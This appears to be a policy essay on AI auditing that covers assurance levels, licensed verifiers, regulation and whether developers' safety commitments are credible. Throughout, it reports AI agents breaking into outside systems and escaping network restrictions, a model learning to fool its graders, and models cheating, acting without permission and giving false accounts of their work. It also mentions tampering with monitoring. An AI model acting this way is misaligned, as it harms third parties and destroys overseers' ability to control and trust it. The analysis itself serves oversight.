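| AAL-3, high | Potentially everything, over several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Large secret training runs and most corner-cutting would have come to light | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
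| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, including hardware, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company is keeping its commitments even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they cannot see. At AAL-2, they collect direct evidence by repeating some of the company's own tests, reading the records of decisions to release a model, and asking staff whether the decisions happened as recorded. They also use statistical fingerprints to check that customers are getting the audited model.

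At AAL-3, auditors also account for the company's computing power. Training a large model takes a lot of it, so if the company's chips did much more work than its declared projects required, the company may be hiding something. Someone other than the company must fund these auditors. AAL-4 assumes an active opponent, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking that a country complies with an arms control treaty.

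They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and that the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI (general-purpose systems within about a year of the state of the art) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies furthest ahead. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

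Nobody has tested whether audits at each proposed level catch what Brundage and colleagues expect. Many of the co-authors also work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit if developers had to commission more audits. But the levels are useful because they make clear what an audit does not show. For example, AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can find mistakes but are unlikely to detect deliberate fraud.

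An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them in an internal test. An AAL-2 audit in June might have found the reports of agents using message boards, since auditors at that level see information about earlier incidents. But the auditors might not have recognized how serious these reports were, since OpenAI's own responders didn't recognize it.

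OpenAI's four pilots resemble AAL-2 in the kinds of records assessors see, but they cover a narrower range of subjects. AAL-2 also relies on the sample representing the whole, and the pilots only partly meet that condition. Suppose that 20 of a company's 1,000 internal test runs show a serious problem and an auditor has time to read 100 of them. An auditor who picks the 100 at random has an 88% chance of seeing at least one run with the problem, but if the company picks them, the chance could be zero. The same risk arises when the company chooses whom the auditor can interview. METR's freedom to set its own priorities within a training run is therefore valuable, although METR covers only OpenAI's largest run for now.

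### Licensed verification organisations

So far, developers have chosen their evaluators and agreed terms with each one. Several proposals would have governments license the evaluators instead. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version in 2023, and the non-profit Fathom has promoted a similar one. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, sets out the Fathom scheme, which works as follows:

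1. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, without prescribing how developers should meet them.
2. It licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against these standards.
3. A developer can opt in. It must then get a certificate from one of the licensed organisations, and in return it gains partial protection from certain kinds of lawsuit.
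4. If an organisation's certificates fail to secure the outcomes, the government can withdraw its licence.

Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Scholl notes that the Fathom proposal does not include this power, so an organisation could only punish a developer by refusing or withdrawing the certificate, and would lose a customer by doing so.

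Supporters see two main advantages. The first is that elected officials would decide how much safety the public wants, while specialists would find out whether a developer provides it. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that this keeps the facts separate from political choices. The second is that the organisations would compete, which should give them a reason to find better and cheaper ways to measure safety, whereas detailed tests written into law would soon be outdated.

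Because these certificates protect developers in court, they are worth paying for even if no customer believes them. A security seal, by contrast, loses its value once buyers stop believing it, because it no longer brings in customers. Strict organisations therefore could not rely on their reputation to attract developers, since lenient ones would be selling the same protection with fewer demands. The protection also creates moral hazard, because victims bear part of the cost of an accident that the developer could have prevented.

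### The credit rating objection

Scholl's main objection comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid credit rating agencies to assess the bundles' safety. If an agency's analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating of AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, just as it would license verification organisations. Certification made little difference, because any penalty for an inflated rating lay years in the future and was too small to threaten the agency, while strictness lost it business immediately.

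Scholl adds that auditors in other fields have also faced only light penalties. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after its client Enron collapsed, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

AI might be worse than finance in one respect. The banks knew what risks they were taking and did not want to lose money, but a buyer of AI services who bears little of the harm from an accident may prefer a developer with a lenient certifier, because that developer can spend more on features. A reader of Scholl's article pointed out that the rating agencies could at least have read every loan in the bundle, whereas nobody can read most of what goes on inside a model.

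The scheme addresses this objection by making a verification organisation's licence depend on outcomes, so an organisation that approved unsafe developers would eventually lose its whole business. But serious accidents are rare, and some would happen even with strict checks. Suppose an organisation certifies five developers, each with a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year if the checks are strict and a 3% chance if they are lenient. The chance of at least one incident is then about 4.9% a year with strict checks and 14.1% with lenient ones. If leniency brings in an extra $2 million a year, and the government always withdraws the licence after an incident, leniency is more profitable unless the licence is worth more than about $22 million.

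The government would probably not withdraw a certifier's licence after every incident, since even a strict certifier would suffer one about every 20 years through bad luck, and withdrawal would force its customers to find a new certifier. If the government withdrew the licence after only one incident in four, the licence would have to be worth about $87 million to deter leniency. Neither Britain's experience with the tachograph laboratory nor the record of accounting firms suggests that governments act readily. The threat of losing a licence is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself.

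### How to prevent a race to leniency

The most direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each leading company contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%, to a common fund. They estimate that this would be between $10 million and $50 million for a large company. On the cost estimates above, $10 million would pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select the assessors and rotate the ones assigned to each company. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled funding.

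Scholl accepts that assigning evaluators at random would weaken their incentive to be lenient, but he argues that it would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the science. This seems too pessimistic, because evaluators could still compete for work from the authority that assigns it. The authority could repeat a sample of audits and give more work to the organisations whose results hold up. Good work is harder to recognise in AI evaluation than in the Gujarat experiment, but the authority would at least be rewarding accuracy rather than leniency.

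Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw auditors' accreditation. They do not recommend a particular way of paying for audits because there is little evidence on the alternatives, and they prefer that researchers study the question first.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in 2026 asking developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, which would make it harder for companies to favour the most compliant evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Brundage and colleagues add that when a company refuses access without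 a good reason, auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a developer can keep a problem out of the audit by refusing access.

A government could also limit the legal protection that a certificate brings, for instance by withdrawing that protection when the developer misled the auditor. Developers would then have less to gain from misleading auditors.

### Laws and voluntary commitments

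The rules governments have adopted so far mostly let developers choose their own evaluators. The weakest is the accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The promise is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces bad publicity but no legal penalty.

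The accord leaves signatories wide discretion over outside assessment, as OpenAI's agreements with four assessors show. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI chose the assessors and negotiated different terms with each. Another signatory could hire a single firm for a few days and make the same claim. Outsiders can learn how the assessments differ only from what the assessors are free to publish.

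The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, where they can find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary, but it brings a presumption that the developer complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act does not require outside evaluation, so NPR describes such evaluation as only a recommendation. As of January 2026, most leading developers had signed the code, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

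Under the code, the developer appoints the evaluator and reports to the EU's AI Office. It has to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Act, as adopted, lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is therefore the only one of these arrangements backed by a substantial financial penalty, although the penalty is for breaking the Act and not for a bad evaluation. The exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator may also matter a good deal while the profession has a few hundred members.

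In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of evaluators. A register helps buyers and regulators see who carries out evaluations, which they often could not do with the laboratories that evaluated certified payment terminals. It does not by itself change who hires the evaluator. Bauer-Kahan, who backed both laws, says that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate and that this can be a conflict of interest.

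Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on two questions that the laws left open: whether to require developers of the most powerful systems to have evaluators working inside the company, and whether to set standards for what counts as an adequate audit. The second may be more important, because an audit requirement means little until somebody defines an adequate audit. The AALs are one possible starting point for such a definition.

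The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote on it in the autumn of 2026. Nearly 30 countries have also backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

People who want stronger oversight disagree about how much legal requirements achieve. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong ones can prevent companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are only trying to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Both may be right, depending on who selects the assessor. If a law makes every developer buy an audit but lets each choose its own auditor, it creates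 many new customers for the most lenient firm. Brundage and colleagues also warn that demand for audits could encourage firms to churn out bad ones.

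## Costly commitments by AI developers

A developer can also try to win trust without waiting for an evaluator or a law. It can publish rules for itself, stop a training run, hold back a finished model or report its own failures. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic did all of these in 2026. But a careless developer also wants to look careful, so outsiders should ask which of these actions such a developer would not copy.

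### A test for commitments

Suppose each week of delay costs an AI developer $100 million, and a reputation for care is worth $500 million. Two developers promise not to release a model until its safeguards are ready. The careful one prepares early and waits two weeks on average, while the careless one would have to wait twelve. Keeping the promise would cost the careful developer $200 million and the careless one $1.2 billion, so only the careful one would gain by keeping it. The promise therefore signals care, as education signals ability in Spence's model of the job market.

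If the careless developer can drop the promise when the wait begins, and loses only $100 million through bad publicity, it will make the promise too and come out $400 million ahead. Outsiders also have to be able to tell whether the safeguards were ready, or it will simply release the model on time. So there are three questions to ask about any commitment:

- Does it cost a careless developer more than a careful one?
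- Can outsiders see that the developer did it?
- Can the developer quietly reverse it?

| Commitment | Costs a careless developer more? | Can outsiders see it? | Can the developer quietly reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause until safeguards are ready | Yes, if it keeps the promise | They can read the promise but rarely check the safeguards | No, but it can do so openly |
| Temporary pause in training | Hardly | Only if the developer announces it | Yes, by restarting |
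| Withholding a model | Probably somewhat | They see that it is missing, but not the test results | Partly, by reusing it in a later model |
| Publishing unfavourable findings | Yes, if they took effort to find | They see what it publishes, but not what it omits | No, but it can publish less next time |
| Letting evaluators in | Yes, if the evaluators choose what to examine | Mostly, if the terms are public | Yes, by letting the contracts run out |

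*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies ideas about signalling between states to AI. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. It describes four kinds:

- Tying hands: making a commitment in public, such as a promise to test models.
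- Sunk costs: paying from the start, for example by building test facilities.
- Instalment costs: accepting a cost that continues into the future, such as regular verification.
- Reducible costs: paying now for something that may pay for itself later, such as models whose workings are easier to interpret.

A signal can be costly in this sense and still reveal little about the sender. A careless developer pays as much to build a test facility as a careful one does, so the facility distinguishes between them only if the careless developer has less use for it. Imbrie and his co-authors also warn that companies may think about the costs differently from governments, and that transparency can conflict with privacy and security.

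### Safety frameworks and the dropped pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was an if-then commitment that required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

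Anthropic (2026) says that the policy led the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Within a few months of the policy's announcement, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic counts this as a success, and it probably did raise standards. But as a result, outsiders could no longer learn much about a developer from whether it had a framework.

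Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unconditional pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now keeps the company's own plans apart from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

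- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until it matches them.

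Neither promise applies in a close race against one careless rival, when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of having a strong safety case, all four would have one only 41% of the time. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions for either promise have been met.

Anthropic's explanation is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also says that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but says it chose to be open instead. The argument about rivals is somewhat persuasive, since a pause transfers customers and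 influence to developers that continue.

But these conditions were largely foreseeable in 2023, and a careless company would have given the same reasons. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. The latter view goes too far, because the old pledge did produce safeguards while they were affordable. Still, Anthropic withdrew the pledge when it thought that keeping it might soon become very expensive, and only expensive promises distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

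The reversal was at least public. Anthropic (2026) keeps a log of every version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, with the changes marked in most of the recent ones. The log shows that Anthropic has strengthened some commitments and weakened others since February. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, which any developer is, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In the July version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That version also requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in its public risk reports. But it guarantees the fully unredacted reports only to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received them. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share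 so widely, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI's framework led to a delay in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

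OpenAI had also stopped some work because of the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI says that the new security measures caused "great cost and delays", and that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The monitoring is an instalment cost, and it is harder to fake than a pause because it continues.

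OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August. By then the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI made both judgements itself, so outsiders could see that it had followed its procedure but not how well.

The delay was expensive whatever its motive. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer who says he is not giving OpenAI's view, argues that developers recover a large part of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 26 weeks and rivals' schedules do not change, a two-week delay uses up about 8% of it. But a careless developer loses the same 8%, and it also has a strong reason to pause after its agents have broken into another company, since a second attack could bring lawsuits and new laws. If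 a careful developer would pause after such an incident 95% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time, a pause raises an outsider's estimate of the probability that the developer is careful only from 50% to 58%.

A pause that no public incident forced would be better evidence. Anthropic disclosed two smaller cases on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after signs that the model was learning to fool its graders. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. It also had commercial reasons, because broken environments produce worse models. But a careless developer would have been less likely to look for such problems, and both cases came before the incidents that Anthropic reported in July. Outsiders could not see either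 case at the time, so they have to rely on the company's account.

The same post revealed that Anthropic had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026), published on 19 August, had contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's statement that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Anthropic's partial pause was probably under way around then. Anthropic's statement is compatible with the later disclosure, because the company stopped only part of its training, but customers comparing the two companies that week would have been misinformed. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and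 privacy work.

OpenAI's safeguards failed again on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August it had said its teams were expected to pause a run if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If this alert was highest-priority, OpenAI missed its own standard by about two hours. Outsiders could notice this only because the August promise was specific. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had added precautions. By mid-November it had engaged METR to look for bad behaviour in its largest training run of its kind, so large-scale training had evidently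 resumed or was about to.

### Warnings that also advertise

When a developer announces that its model is dangerous, it also signals that the model is capable. *Path to Astra* warns that the model can attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also reports a perfect score on a test of hacking skill, says the model exploits software flaws more successfully than its predecessor while generating far less output, and promises the model will be available soon. Similarly, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

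Warning people without describing the danger would be difficult, and defenders need the details. OpenAI also weakened its own headline by explaining that Astra might have seen the test's problems in training, and that it had built a newer test for this reason. The warnings may also have cost the developers sales. According to Hyperdimensional, the US government withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. A developer that calls its next model dangerous therefore risks restrictions on its sales. But the loss depends on how dangerous the model seems, and would be about the same for a careful developer as for a careless one, so a warning is weak evidence about the company, though it is useful information about the model.

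### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users. In tests it sometimes acted without asking permission or gave a false account of what it had done. Mint reports that OpenAI had to balance making a model persist at difficult tasks against preventing it from taking unauthorised actions.

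OpenAI's decision to give up GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of care than the August pause. The model was nearly finished and, unlike some of OpenAI's other models, had not caused a public incident. A developer that skipped the tests would have had no reason to stop work on it.

Commercial motives could also explain the delay. A business customer can discover that an agent exceeded its instructions or lied about its work, so obedience and honesty are partly experience qualities, and a bad release would have lost OpenAI customers. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny a day before its developer conference. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to train the model's base further and build new GPT-6 models from it, so much of the cost is reducible.

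Outsiders also can't see what standard a model must meet for release. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original report did not name the evaluations. Without the names and scores, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a later model built on the same base has fixed the problems. OpenAI had earlier released GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that METR caught cheating unusually often. The company may have raised its standard since then, or it may compare each model only with the previous one.

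### Publishing unfavourable findings

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, risks and test results. Unfavourable findings in a system card can be a good signal of a developer's care, because a developer that hasn't looked for problems has none to report, but this depends on which product the findings make look worse. OpenAI reported that its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, while the new model, Astra, made no such attempts. The 56% figure made Astra look better, so even a careless developer would have been willing to publish it.

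Anthropic's account of its own incidents was more damaging to the company. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier system cards had described both underlying faults, a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. But readers could not have learned from the cards how serious these faults were. The admission casts doubt on the reassuring parts of every earlier card, including those for models still on sale.

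Anthropic published its August post after the incidents had become public, when silence would have looked bad. In the post, Anthropic also makes the flattering claim that its work in the spring is a major reason its released models are unlikely to behave worse. To support this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments and showed that the model attacked simulated outside systems more than its released models did. This is real evidence, though Anthropic designed the simulations. Its admissions also support its call for a verifiable slowdown across the industry, which would bind its rivals too.

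### The pledges to admit evaluators

In September 2026 both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. The promise could be a strong signal, because a careless developer has more to fear from evaluators who can read its records. The signal loses most of its value if the developer chooses the evaluators and the records they can read.

The results were mixed. Anthropic brought in Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's products, and planned for METR to independently review its models' unauthorised actions. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this plan as bringing METR inside the company. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors gave them less access than Altman had promised.

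OpenAI may be starting small, or it may have wanted credit for a broad promise before negotiating narrower terms. Renewals will be a better guide than the first contracts, because a company can end the arrangement without breaking any promise by letting a contract lapse after a few months. If Apollo or METR publishes something embarrassing and OpenAI invites that group back with the same access or more, OpenAI will have done something a careless developer would probably avoid.

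### Signals that would be harder to fake

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on good evidence about its competitors, so they will rarely apply unless competitors can prove that they are careful. Miles Brundage made a similar argument about two years earlier. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that companies and countries cut corners because they fear that others are doing so, and would find it easier to be careful if they could see that others were. By "benign" he means that a system or organisation is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should have high confidence in four things:

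- The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or let thieves take its technology and cause one.
- Its statements about risks and precautions are complete and accurate.
- So are its statements about how people use its technology.
- It does not plan deliberate harm, and any change of plan would be visible early enough for others to act.

Brundage thought that no testing before release had come close to this standard. AI has many uses, and the evidence that would reassure outsiders may also reveal trade secrets or weaken security. He is somewhat encouraged by arms control, where rivals inspect each other's nuclear sites and inspectors visit chemical factories without stealing their methods. He proposes working out what information outsiders need, tracking computing power so that nobody can hide a large project, combining inspections with regulation, and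 paying for research and public trials. He models the trials on an experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions.

He also wants a worldwide system of rewards for people who report false claims, for example by revealing that a company showed auditors the wrong model. If 50 employees know that a claim is false, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 39% chance that at least one does. A reward that raised each person's chance to 5% would increase this to 92%. The payments would need safeguards, since they could tempt people to leak secrets or stage the offence themselves. The dismissals at OpenAI probably make reporting less likely.

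Developers could also make their pledges harder to drop by committing to a notice period. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so it may give no notice. In the example of the two developers, an eight-week notice period would cost the careless one $800 million in delay before it could abandon its promise, more than the $500 million that the reputation is worth. The rule would barely affect the careful one, which needs only two weeks.

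A developer may have honest reasons to refuse an eight-week notice period. Brundage concedes that convincing signals may require giving up more flexibility than some parties will accept, and a company that expects its rivals to race ahead might not want to wait eight weeks to respond. Someone outside the company would also need to enforce the notice period, or the developer could abandon that promise as well.
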